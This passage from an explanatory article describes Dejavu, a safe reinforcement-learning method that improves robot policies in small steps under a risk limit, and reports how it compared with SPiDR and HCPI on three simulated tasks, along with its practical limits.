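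The baseline also has to try the candidate's actions sometimes. If it always shoves gently, its runs provide no data on firm shoves, and calculating the weights requires dividing by zero. Dejavu therefore keeps each candidate close to the current baseline, so it improves in small steps. Capping large weights is a more serious problem because it makes a candidate look safer than it is.

Dejavu's tests used three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each and deliberately optimistic training simulators. Dejavu stayed within its permitted risk on all three tasks and earned more reward than SPiDR and HCPI, the two other methods that stayed safe. HCPI, an older testing method, hardly improved on its first policy. SPiDR needed no data from the target system, but the researchers had to tune its penalty for each task. An algorithm that learned directly on the target system earned the most reward but often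 broke the cost limit.

Two of the tasks allowed 10 million steps on the target system, which would take a robot about 93 hours at 30 steps a second. The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent and that the real system never changes, so a worn motor or a weakening battery could invalidate it.
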